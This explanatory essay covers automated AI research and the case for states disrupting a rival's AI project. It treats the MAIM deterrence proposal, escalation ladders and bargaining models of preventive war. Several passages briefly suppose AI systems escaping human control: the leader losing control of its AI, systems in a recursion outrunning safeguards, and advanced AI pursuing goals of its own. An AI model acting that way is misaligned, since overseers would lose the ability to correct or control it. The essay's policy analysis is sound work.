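# Automated AI research and the argument for disrupting a rival's AI project before its lead becomes permanent

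## Automated AI research and why a rival might want to stop it

Automated AI research is AI research and development carried out by AI systems with little or no human labour. No company has achieved this yet, though several intend to. Some strategists argue that the first project to do so would progress faster and faster as each advance sped up the next, and that its lead would soon become too large for anyone to close. A rival who wanted to stop it, they argue, would therefore have to act before that happened. The best-known policy based on this reasoning is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in March 2025, under which states would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to disable any project that attempted it. "Disruption" here covers anything a rival might do to slow or stop a project, from covert sabotage to open attack.

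### How AI research is done

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function that gets its abilities from training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs improve. Much of AI research is a search for better ways to do this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) splits the work into stages. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which are worth trying. They design an experiment, which mostly means writing and debugging code and assembling data. They then run it, which can mean just starting a program or closely managing a job across many machines. Finally, they analyse the results and use them to come up with new ideas. Changes that work in small experiments may go into a full training run, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months.

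All of this takes computing power, and a laboratory never has enough. It has to divide its chips between experiments, large training runs and, increasingly, the AI models that help its staff with research. A laboratory can get a better model by buying more chips or by finding better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026 algorithmic progress cut the training time for a model on a par with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700. Artificial researchers could speed up the search for better algorithms without a new data centre.

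AI already contributes to every stage of AI research, but much more to some than to others. It is furthest along in coding. Chan and colleagues note that AI was generating half of the new code at Google by early 2026. Models also chart results and find patterns across experiments. They can help monitor large training runs for problems, but there is little data on how well they do this. AI's contribution is hardest to judge in what researchers call taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running on the available chips. A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, finds signs that AI's taste is improving fast, though the evidence is less clear than for coding. In one of the report's examples, an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97 per cent improvement in performance, against 23 per cent for two human researchers with a similar amount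 of time. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have said they expect full automation by 2028, but it is still unclear whether the partial automation of 2026 is speeding up AI progress as a whole.

### Assistance, automation and acceleration

People use the word "automation" loosely in this debate. Chan and colleagues use it for any use of AI in the research process, from a model that suggests hypotheses to whole teams of artificial researchers. The argument for disruption depends on distinguishing several things that this definition groups together.

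Companies now do AI-assisted research, in which people still choose the problems and judge the answers. The steps that people do themselves limit how fast the research can go. If coding takes half of a project's time and an AI cuts that to nothing, the project finishes in half the time, and further improvements in coding can't make it any faster.

Automated AI research removes that ceiling, because no step has to wait for a person. A laboratory could run as many copies of its best AI researcher as its chips allowed, day and night, each working much faster than a human. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that even if AI could match human researchers at equal cost, companies might keep employing the humans because new methods spread slowly or because regulation required it.

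Automating AI research does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster with no growth in human researchers or computing power. Suppose a laboratory where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips finds a way to run its models with half the computing power. It now has, in effect, twice as many researchers. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. If the next halving takes three times as much work, the doubled workforce needs 1.5 times as long to find it, and progress slows despite full automation. If the next halving takes only 1.5 times as much work, it arrives in three quarters of the time, and if that pattern holds, the one after it comes sooner still. Whether AI research is more like the first case or the second is an empirical question.

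Acceleration also doesn't strictly require full automation. In the basic model that Cunningham and colleagues use, a fixed number of people keep doing part of the research, and progress can still accelerate on its own if the AI's contribution feeds back strongly enough into the next round of improvements. This matters for anyone who wants to treat full automation as the moment of danger, because a project might fully automate its research without runaway progress, or see runaway progress begin while people still do part of the work.

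### From Good's machine to the 2025 debate

The idea predates the companies now pursuing it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design a better one, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Ord (2026) makes explicit Good's implicit point that this step repeats. The first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is a better AI researcher than the one that built it.

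"Unquestionably" was too strong. Cunningham and colleagues object that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs short of something it cannot produce, such as chips or data.

Good's passage is about machines and mankind, not rival states. The standard term in the strategic half of the argument, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined it as a lead in technology and other assets big enough for complete domination of the world. In the debate over AI and war, the term means a position so strong that no rival, even a nuclear-armed one, can effectively resist.

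*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, and the replies anticipated much of the later debate. One reader argued that the United States came close to world domination in 1945, and might have achieved it had it been willing to drop its first few atom bombs on Soviet cities and keep building more. Another answered that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing a huge part of its territory, army and factories, and that losing a few cities would more likely have led it to overrun the rest of Europe. In the most useful comment, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Short of that, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional. Automated research matters to strategists largely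 because it is the most obvious way for such fast change to happen.

By 2025, writers on strategy had combined the two ideas. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would give a decisive military advantage, even against nuclear deterrents. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, treats superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation, not just as another weapon. It distinguishes between a lesser outcome, in which the leading state can subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, and a "strategic monopoly" (another name for a decisive strategic advantage), which would overturn deterrence entirely.

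*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) most bluntly states the combined hypothesis that AI's military potential and runaway automated research will, if the race plays out, eventually let the leading superpower neutralise any adversary quickly and with little or no loss to itself. Some people doubted this from the start. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of task), sets out the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones. These have to be manufactured, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software.

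If the state in second place believes there is a fair chance of permanent subjection, it has a reason to want the leader's project stopped, even if it is not sure that the hypothesis is true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the mere possibility of taking over the world by reaching superintelligence first could set off an intense security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make the others less safe. The rival may also have a reason unconnected with the leader's ambitions. The same work argues that humanity could lose control of AI altogether in an arms race, and the rival would suffer the consequences of an accident in someone else's laboratory.

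### Leads, strikes and deterrence

A leader's advantage can be measured in time or in capability, and one can shrink while the other grows. The time lead is the number of months the rival needs to reach the leader's current level. The capability gap is how much more capable the leader's AI is than the rival's at the same moment. If the leader is six months ahead and both sides' systems double in capability every six months, the leader's AI is twice as capable as the rival's. If both sides speed up until capability doubles every month, a six-month lead amounts to six doublings, which makes the leader's AI 64 times as capable. Even if the rival halved the time lead to three months, the leader's AI would still be eight times as capable. Ord's list of the dangers of AI that improves AI includes this wider capability gap over a rival only a few months behind.

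Strategists also distinguish two kinds of first strike. A pre-emptive attack hits an enemy that seems about to attack, as when Israel struck Egypt in 1967 and began the Six-Day War. A preventive attack aims to stop a future shift in power, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981. *Striking First*, a 2006 RAND study, distinguishes them by motive, with the pre-emptive attacker wanting to strike first rather than second and the preventive attacker wanting to fight sooner rather than later. International law accepts a truly pre-emptive attack as self-defence and usually rejects a preventive one. Bombing a data centre because of what its owner might be able to do next year would be preventive, even if the government ordering the attack considered it urgent.

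A threat may make a strike on a rival's AI project unnecessary. Deterrence means discouraging someone from acting by making them expect to end up worse off if they do. Deterrence by denial makes the act seem likely to fail. For example, a state might convince a rival that sabotage would cripple any fully automated AI research project before the rival benefited from it. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure of the act, such as a trade embargo in response to the project.

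### Who is arguing

MAIM is a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They take the danger of a strategic monopoly seriously and want states to deter attempts to gain one.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, agree with much of this view but are more pessimistic about the outcome. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that a national project racing to superintelligence would by default automate the development of AI first, and then of the other technologies that bring a decisive strategic advantage. It calls this a bad strategy for the country pursuing it, because advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own.

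RAND, the American policy research organisation, has no single position on this. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess the MAIM proposal. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine whether states would go to war over AGI and judge the probability low in absolute terms. RAND has also published a strategy called AGI Rideout, under which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled adversaries, without trying to change the pace of AI progress. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a smaller think tank, has examined whether MAIM-style deterrence could work.

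Others in the debate work mainly on the technical premise. Chan and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) have proposed metrics that companies and governments could use to track how far automation has gone and how it affects the pace of progress. Economists such as Cunningham and colleagues model the feedback loop of self-improvement and try to estimate its strength. They mostly leave out war and deterrence, but the case for acting early depends heavily on their estimates.

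The central question is whether a rival who wants to keep the leader from gaining a permanent advantage must disrupt the leader's project before it automates AI research.

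## The case for disrupting a rival before its research is automated

The argument that it must has five premises and a conclusion. In its strongest form it runs as follows.

1. Once AI systems do the work of AI research, progress keeps speeding up by itself.
2. The leader's advantage then grows until no rival can catch up.
3. An advantage that large threatens the rival's survival, because it would defeat even a nuclear deterrent.
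4. The leader cannot credibly promise restraint. Whatever it says today, nothing could hold it to its word afterwards.
5. The rival can disrupt the leader's project now, but will not be able to once the leader is far enough ahead.
6. The rival must therefore act first, before the leader automates its research.

Many writers who defend one of these premises doubt another, and some who accept most of them are trying to prevent an attack.

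### Who defends which premise

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an analysis of what superpowers would do if nobody coordinated to prevent dangerous AI, comes closest to making the whole argument. It expects access to AI capabilities to outweigh every other factor in world politics. If the best AI is also the fastest at improving AI, the leader's advantage can only grow until it becomes decisive. If progress is predictable or the leader's research is visible, trailing states will at some point realise that they face total loss unless they stop the leader's programme. They are then likely to attack it, which would start a highly destructive war between superpowers. The analysis presents this as a forecast of what rivals would do and treats it as a disaster. The forecast depends on AI research being automated, and the analysis considers the future much harder to predict if AI progress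 levels off before then.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls fully autonomous AI research "intelligence recursion" and predicts that it will bring fast, self-reinforcing progress, giving a lasting advantage to the first state that fully automates its research. However, full automation alone would not guarantee this.

*Situational Awareness* makes the boldest claims about how small a lead could be decisive. Aschenbrenner compares the situation to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and the Iraqis lost tens of thousands. Aschenbrenner argues that if superintelligence produced a century of military progress in less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. If progress accelerated enough, even a few months might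 be decisive, because that could be the gap between roughly human-level AI and AI that is far better than any human, and a state that fell that far behind might never catch up.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison doesn't cover the hardest case, a rival that has them. For that case, Aschenbrenner relies on forecasts that better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would disable an enemy's nuclear forces, and robot factories would produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

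But *Situational Awareness* also gives a reason to doubt that a lead would last. Aschenbrenner thinks China could steal the leader's algorithms, or even a finished copy of its automated researcher, and start its own acceleration. The essay recommends much tighter security at American laboratories. If that worked, China would lose its easiest way of staying in the race and would have more reason to consider disrupting the American projects.

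The political scientist James Fearon, whose theory of war underlies the rest of the argument, is the most prominent critic of the claim about survival. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI will not end mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack. A state could never test a plan to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once under real conditions. The enemy could meanwhile use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. On this view, even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear equal.

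Even if Fearon is right, an attack may be no less likely. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Even if a disarming strike is unrealistic, a government that fears its rival will soon be capable of one may attack to prevent it. The argument can therefore help predict war even if its premise is false. But anyone using it to advise a government to attack needs the premise to be true, because otherwise the war would be fought to prevent a threat that doesn't exist.

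*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is the fullest treatment of why restraint is hard to promise. It examines how the United States could convince other countries in advance that it would not destroy them if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. One obstacle is the size of the shift in power. States usually make promises believable by staking something, such as money or their reputation. That works only if a state would lose more than it gained by breaking the promise, and the gains from permanent dominance could exceed any stake a state could offer. Money that seems a great deal today might also be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. The other obstacle is that intentions change. The officials who make the promise may be out of office when it matters, or they may develop new ambitions once dominance is within reach.

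Patell and Guest think the problem is much easier if the rival is uncertain, as any real government would be. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that Washington would use it for conquest. It may also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case the promise only has to last until the rival catches up. In any of these cases, a modest increase in the rival's confidence could keep it from attacking. The claim that no promise could be credible is therefore strongest when the rival is sure of the first three premises.

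The argument that disruption would work now is based on the physical size of today's AI projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates both the visibility of frontier AI training and the potential for sabotage as high, because training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. A state could bury its data centres, but that would raise the cost of a project to hundreds of billions of dollars and make the site very hard to enlarge if the project later needed ten times as many chips.

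The claim that disruption will stop working has less support. It would be true if researchers learned to train powerful models on few enough chips to hide, or if the leader's AI became so good at defence that no attack could succeed. Neither has to happen when research is automated, because a laboratory that automated its research tomorrow would still run it in the same buildings and on the same chips.

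### Before automation, or before it is too late

The conclusion as stated is therefore stronger than the premises support. They imply that the rival must act before the leader's advantage grows out of reach. This looser form of the argument leaves the rival free to wait until automated research is under way. The strict form, under which the rival must act before automation, needs the further premise that after automation there will be too little time to respond, or no response that still works.

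Aschenbrenner's timetable somewhat supports the strict form. If only months separate human-level AI from something far superior, a government that starts to deliberate when automation begins could easily finish too late. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, on artificial superintelligence (ASI), sets out the opposite view, that an intelligence explosion would be rapid by historical standards but probably slow enough for China to detect and respond to, especially in the early stages as the leader scales up its automated research.

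Waiting also lets a government learn more about the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed opponent from doing something that looks harmless, but much more plausible if the opponent's leading AIs were evidently in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Evidence that strong would mostly come after automation. Under the strict form of the argument, a government would therefore have to take an enormous risk when it has the least reason to believe in the danger.

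Most of the works that supply the premises fit the looser form better. *Superintelligence Strategy*, for example, describes states disabling a project before it nears completion, which need not mean before it automates its research. The strict form is attractive in practice because automation sounds like a clear event that a government could watch for. But acceleration could begin earlier, so a rival that waited for full automation might miss the start of the process it feared.

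### Why a bargain might fail

Either form of the argument needs a reason why the two states would not make a deal. War destroys things both sides value, so some agreement should usually leave each better off than fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* illustrates this with an imaginary Strongland that has an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville. If the two divided what they were disputing roughly in proportion to their strength, both would avoid the losses of war.

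*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the modern explanation of why states sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that each side has private information about its strength and determination, and an incentive to bluff. AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles, so both sides could easily expect to win. The other reason is a commitment problem. A rising power cannot bind itself not to exploit its later strength, so a bargain made today may not hold. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* finds both problems in the approach to superintelligence, especially the commitment problem.

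Fearon shows how this could lead to war even if both sides know everything about each other. In Fearon's model, a rising state and a declining state divide something valuable in each of an endless series of periods. The rising state makes a demand, and the declining state accepts it or fights. Whoever wins a war takes everything from then on. In the first period, the rising state would win with probability p₁, and in every later period with the higher probability p₂. The most it can do to keep the peace now is to give up everything for one period. Once it is stronger, it will demand as much as the other side will tolerate. The declining state therefore attacks at once if

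δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is its cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much it values a benefit next period compared with the same benefit now. The larger the coming shift in power, the more likely this is to hold.

In the AI case, the leader is the rising state. The rival is behind in AI, but it counts as the declining state because it has a better chance of stopping the leader now than it will have later. Fearon's declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once the other side had grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. The rival can have the same fear without thinking the leader is malicious, because it can foresee that even a fairly moderate leader would have an incentive to demand more once it could.

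The rising state has a reason to limit its growth, or to hand over some of its new strength, if that would prevent an attack. Fearon finds a precedent in earlier centuries of European diplomacy, when states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains. A leader in AI might share its technology for the same reason, but this would help only if the rival could be sure of continuing to receive it.

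Historians had described the same motive long before Fearon put it into equations. They often speak of a closing window, a period in which a state can still fight on good terms but knows that it soon won't be able to. A. J. P. Taylor considered every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 preventive at the outset. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera connected such wars to the difficulty of making credible commitments. Jack Levy, another political scientist, argued that the preventive motive seldom causes a war on its own. Fearon reaches a similar conclusion about 1914. Fear of Russia's growing strength made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

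Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of war. A state that is weak now but about to become strong must offer its opponent enough to prevent an attack. The amount it can credibly promise is limited, because once strong it will not accept less than it could get by fighting. If the most it can promise is worth less to the opponent than fighting today, the opponent attacks. In general, bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by avoiding war.

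Powell also treats the cost of war differently. In Fearon's model it is a single payment, which becomes negligible beside an endless stream of future benefits, so that for very patient states almost any lasting decline justifies an attack. Powell has war destroy a fraction d of the benefits in every later period. If the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ, a patient opponent attacks only if

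Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of everything, the rising state's chance of winning has to increase by more than 0.25 in a single step to cause an attack. The argument therefore depends heavily on the speed of AI progress. A sudden increase of 0.5 would be enough, while five separate increases of 0.1 would each be too small and would leave time for a new bargain in between.

If war would destroy half of everything, Δ would have to be greater than 1. No probability can rise that far, so an attack would never make sense. For two nuclear powers, this conclusion depends on war remaining just as destructive later, because the leader keeps making concessions to avoid its own losses in a war. A decisive strategic advantage of the kind Aschenbrenner describes would let the leader disarm the rival with hardly any losses, so it would have no reason to concede anything. A sufficiently patient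 rival might accept terrible losses to avoid that situation. Whether AI could neutralise a nuclear deterrent therefore affects both how much the rival stands to lose and whether any bargain could hold.

Powell describes another route to war that involves no sudden shift in power. A state may be able to deter its enemy indefinitely but find the expense so great that it prefers to fight. In a 1953 letter to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower worried that the permanent cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A state that had to match a much richer opponent's spending on AI every year might come to think the same way.

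### A two-period example

A small example shows how these considerations fit together. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates of anything.

Suppose the leader and the rival are competing for a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and both value the future as much as the present. If the rival strikes now, it has a 0.6 chance of winning and keeping the prize for both periods. Striking reduces its payoff by 0.1 whether or not it succeeds. A strike is therefore worth 2 × 0.6 − 0.1, or 1.1.

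If the rival holds back, the most the leader can give it in the first period is the whole prize, which is worth 1. What the leader must offer in the second period depends on the rival's chance of winning a war by then. If that chance has fallen to 0.1, the rival would lose as much by fighting as it could expect to win, so the leader can offer it nothing. The best possible bargain is then worth 1.0 in total, less than the 1.1 the rival expects from striking now, so it strikes. If its chance has fallen only to 0.3, the leader must offer it 0.2 in the second period to avoid a war. That makes the best bargain worth 1.2, so the rival waits. The two options are equal if its chance falls to 0.2.

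These results rest on Fearon's assumption that the leader dictates the later terms. Powell allows the leader to promise more, as long as it still does at least as well as it would by fighting. If the leader would also lose 0.1 from war, it can credibly promise the rival another 0.2 in the second period.

| Rival's later chance of prevailing | Value of striking now | Best bargain if the leader dictates later terms | Best bargain if the leader concedes all it credibly can |
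|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 (no fall) | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

With the more generous terms, the rival waits in every case. So even a fall from 0.6 to 0.1 does not always lead to a strike. The outcome also depends on who has more bargaining power in later negotiations.

The rival may not know whether its chance will fall. Suppose it believes that its chance will either drop to 0.1 or stay at 0.6, and that the leader will dictate the later terms. Waiting is worth 1.0 if the drop happens and 1.5 if it doesn't, so the rival strikes only if it considers the drop more than 80 per cent likely. That standard is hard to meet when the argument has several steps. Suppose the rival is 90 per cent sure of each of three steps: that automation will make progress self-sustaining, that the leader's advantage would then grow out of reach, and that such an advantage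 would ruin the rival's chances. It is only 73 per cent sure that all three will happen, so it waits.

Adding a third period in which the rival's chance stays at 0.1 changes the answer. A strike is then worth 1.7 and the best bargain only 1.1, or 1.3 if the leader concedes all it credibly can. When the leader dictates terms, the rival now strikes if it thinks the drop is more than 40 per cent likely, so the rival that was 73 per cent sure attacks. The argument therefore depends as much on how long the lead lasts as on how large it is. A government that expects to catch up in a few years has much less reason to strike than one that expects to stay behind for ever.

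The example also assumes that the rival must decide before it knows whether the drop is coming. If it could find out first and still strike with a 0.6 chance of success, it would lose nothing by waiting. The same condition separates the two forms of the argument, because the strict form is right only if the rival cannot count on finding out while it can still act.

### What the example leaves out

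In the example, a rival that prevails keeps the prize for good, but real disruption might only delay the leader. If success brought the rival the prize for the first period only, and its chance then fell to 0.1 as before, a strike would be worth 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5, compared with the 1.0 it could get from a bargain. A rival that expected the leader to rebuild within months would have to strike repeatedly, probably with less chance of success each time.

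The example counts retaliation only as part of the fixed cost of 0.1. If the cost were 0.3, the strike would be worth 0.9, and the rival would accept a bargain worth 1.0 even though it expected to have almost no chance later. For two nuclear powers, the possible cost has no obvious upper limit. Patell and Guest still think a government might risk nuclear war if it believed its country's survival was at stake. The example also lets only the rival attack, whereas Burdette and Demelash think preventive war is more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

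The example also assumes that the leader controls its own AI, so that whatever the rival loses, the leader gains. But the leader might lose control. Suppose the rival's chance will fall to 0.3 and it would normally prefer to wait. If it believes there is more than an even chance that the leader will lose control before the second period and leave both of them with nothing, the bargain is worth less than 1.1 and the rival strikes. This assumes the rival wouldn't take the same risk with its own project. A promise of restraint from the leader's government wouldn't help, because the government could not bind an AI it no longer controlled. But a leader that believed in the danger would have its own reason to slow down, and the two states might then find an agreement that neither would want to break.

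## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: deterrence aimed at automated research

MAIM, as *Superintelligence Strategy* sets it out, depends on the hope that a rival could stop the leader's project with a threat, without having to attack it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the threat alone could be enough.

MAIM is the first part of a three-part strategy. The second is to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and the third is to compete with other powers in safer ways, for instance by making more chips and drones at home. The paper offers this strategy as an alternative to an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, in which the United States would race ahead and then dictate terms to everyone else.

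### What counts as a bid for dominance

A bid for dominance, in the paper's sense, is a state's attempt to gain a strategic monopoly through AI. Using AI to run consumer services or make factories more productive does not count. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview, Hendrycks named robotics, chips and drones as fields in which the superpowers could safely keep competing. He also doubted that an AI with expert knowledge of viruses would lead them to sabotage each other. Such an AI is most dangerous in the hands of terrorists, so the superpowers have a common interest in controlling it. An AI that could locate nuclear submarines would be more likely to provoke sabotage, because it would directly threaten a rival's deterrent.

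Even a failed bid for superintelligence can provoke a rival. The paper maps the possible outcomes of an American Manhattan Project for AI. In one, the United States gets ahead of China, automates its AI research and keeps control of the process, but produces neither superintelligence nor a new weapon. The balance of power barely changes, yet China still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. In other outcomes, China sabotages the project or overtakes it, or someone loses control and everyone dies. The paper describes extreme escalation as the typical result.

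On this account, a rival does not need to know what the leader intends. If the leader loses control of its AI, the rival may perish with everyone else. If the leader keeps control and the AI is powerful, the rival is at the leader's mercy. The argument avoids the question of the leader's motives, but it leaves out the case in which the leader keeps control and its AI is capable but not overwhelming. The paper itself includes that case among the possible outcomes, and a rival that thought it likely would have much less to fear.

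Rehman and colleagues at RAND had called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that this description fits a bid for total dominance much better, and that threatening to disrupt such a bid is self-defence. They argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war.

International law usually rejects preventive attacks, but if building the AI already counts as aggression, disabling it is a form of defence. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet see building it as aggression, but they expect opinion to change as security officials understand the stakes. A government that acted before then would probably look like the aggressor to most of the world.

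### Why the line falls at the recursion

States cannot observe one another's ambitions, so a deterrent has to be tied to something a project does. *Superintelligence Strategy* singles out the intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research.

Hendrycks illustrated this to the interviewer with OpenAI, which had perhaps 200 researchers at the time. With an AI that was very good at AI research, it could run 100,000 copies, each working at 100 times human speed, which would be a 50,000-fold increase in labour. Progress would speed up by much less, since experiments would still have to wait for chips, but the paper's argument requires a far smaller speedup. If research went ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year.

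A steady tenfold speed-up would be alarming even if progress never became self-sustaining. If the leader starts six months ahead and automation makes its research ten times faster, while the rival continues at today's pace, then a year later the leader will be ahead by nine and a half years of progress at today's pace. The recursion therefore matters to MAIM even without an intelligence explosion, though an explosion would widen the gap further.

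The recursion also makes a better threshold than AGI, which the paper considers too vague to be useful. AI abilities develop unevenly, and a system might transform weapons research while still being unable to fold laundry. Governments would then argue about whether AGI had arrived instead of deciding what to do. The paper recommends tying policy to specific dangerous capabilities and names three: fully autonomous AI research, very advanced cyberattack skills, and expert-level virology. It expects superintelligence to come from a recursion, so a threshold at fully autonomous AI research would block the most likely route to dominance without restricting ordinary uses of AI.

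Loss of control is most likely at the same point. AI systems in a recursion design their own successors, whose abilities could outrun the safeguards people had prepared. Preventing this would take careful human inspection, which would greatly slow the recursion, so a racing state would be tempted to skip the inspection. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore expect even a leading state's allies to be gravely worried if the leader began a recursion.

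"Fully autonomous" is hard to apply as a red line because a leader could keep a few dozen employees approving its AI's decisions and deny that it had crossed the line. Hendrycks and Khoja think a red line can start out vague and become clearer through talks, but their critics dispute this.

### Description and recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes one claim about how the world is and another about what governments should do, and a reader can accept either without the other.

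The paper's descriptive claim is that MAIM is already the default, because rivals have both the motive and the means to disable a bid for dominance. It estimates that a large data centre would take three to five times as long to build underground, and rivals could interfere throughout the construction. Hendrycks thinks a state could not hide the project, because satellites would pick up a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. They also point out that intelligence agencies and military cyber units routinely prepare for this kind of operation, so they don't need to be persuaded that superintelligence is near before they start.

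All this shows that projects are vulnerable. Deterrence also requires the people running a project to believe that a rival would exploit the vulnerability, and the paper is less consistent about this. Its abstract says that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Elsewhere it says that they are "already approaching" such a dynamic, or that it "may soon exist". Hendrycks was more careful in the interview with Frazier and colleagues, saying that the paper described where the world might be later. Hendrycks did not claim that China was thinking in these terms in March 2025.

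The behaviour of AI companies also counts against the claim that deterrence was already working. Hendrycks and Khoja report that most frontier companies are planning for a recursion, and quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage. They take this as evidence that states should take the recursion seriously. But companies that expected foreign governments to wreck the effort would be unlikely to plan it so openly. The best-supported version of the descriptive claim is that rivals could disrupt a project if they chose to. The claim that they will do so is a forecast, and the claim that the leaders already hold back for fear of disruption looks wrong.

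The paper recommends that states accept this mutual vulnerability and manage it. It says it does not advocate attacking other countries' AI facilities, and compares itself to Cold War studies that analysed mutual assured destruction without advocating nuclear war. That is partly fair, but the paper also advises states to improve their means of sabotage and make sure everyone knows they are ready to use them. A threat deters only if the other side expects the state to carry it out, so a government that followed this advice would need to be prepared to act. Hendrycks and Khoja come closer to endorsing action, saying that disruption would "clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were building the next generation by themselves.

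The paper's summary has also circulated in two wordings, one a prediction of attacks and the other a prediction of threats. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an online post of the summary, rival states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the April 2025 version, they threaten to sabotage destabilising projects "for deterrence". Oscar Delaney of IAPS reads the whole argument as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop their rivals from racing to superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety, on a page promoting the paper, treats it as a plan and calls on policymakers to "put this strategy into action".

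### Keeping the threat from causing a war

Whether or not the forecast is right, it would be dangerous for states to sabotage one another's AI projects without any shared understanding, because a government might mistake a minor intrusion for the start of a war. Most of the paper's practical advice is meant to prevent such a mistake.

The main device is an escalation ladder, a list of possible responses in order of severity. The least severe is spying, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on facilities and, finally, wider hostilities. A state would start with the milder responses and escalate only if the project continued. The paper describes physical attacks as probably unnecessary. Both sides have to know the ladder in advance, and each has to know that the other knows it, so that neither mistakes a limited act for something worse.

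The paper also recommends building large data centres far from cities. Hendrycks compared this to the nuclear powers' later practice of aiming at each other's military bases instead of their populations. The power supply matters too, since an attack on a power plant that also served a city would hurt many people who had nothing to do with AI.

The paper also recommends that states leave their projects exposed. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, because a side that could shield itself might be tempted to strike first. The paper proposes a similar understanding that nobody will fortify data centres against sabotage, since even a rumour of fortification could convince a rival that a bid for dominance was under way. Hendrycks extended the argument to secrecy, saying that securing American laboratories against a superpower's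 spies would take many years, damage their competitiveness and make the world less stable. This is close to the opposite of Aschenbrenner's advice. It is also hard to reconcile with the second part of the strategy, which calls for better protection of AI models against theft by terrorists, because laboratories would have to keep terrorists out while remaining open to Chinese intelligence.

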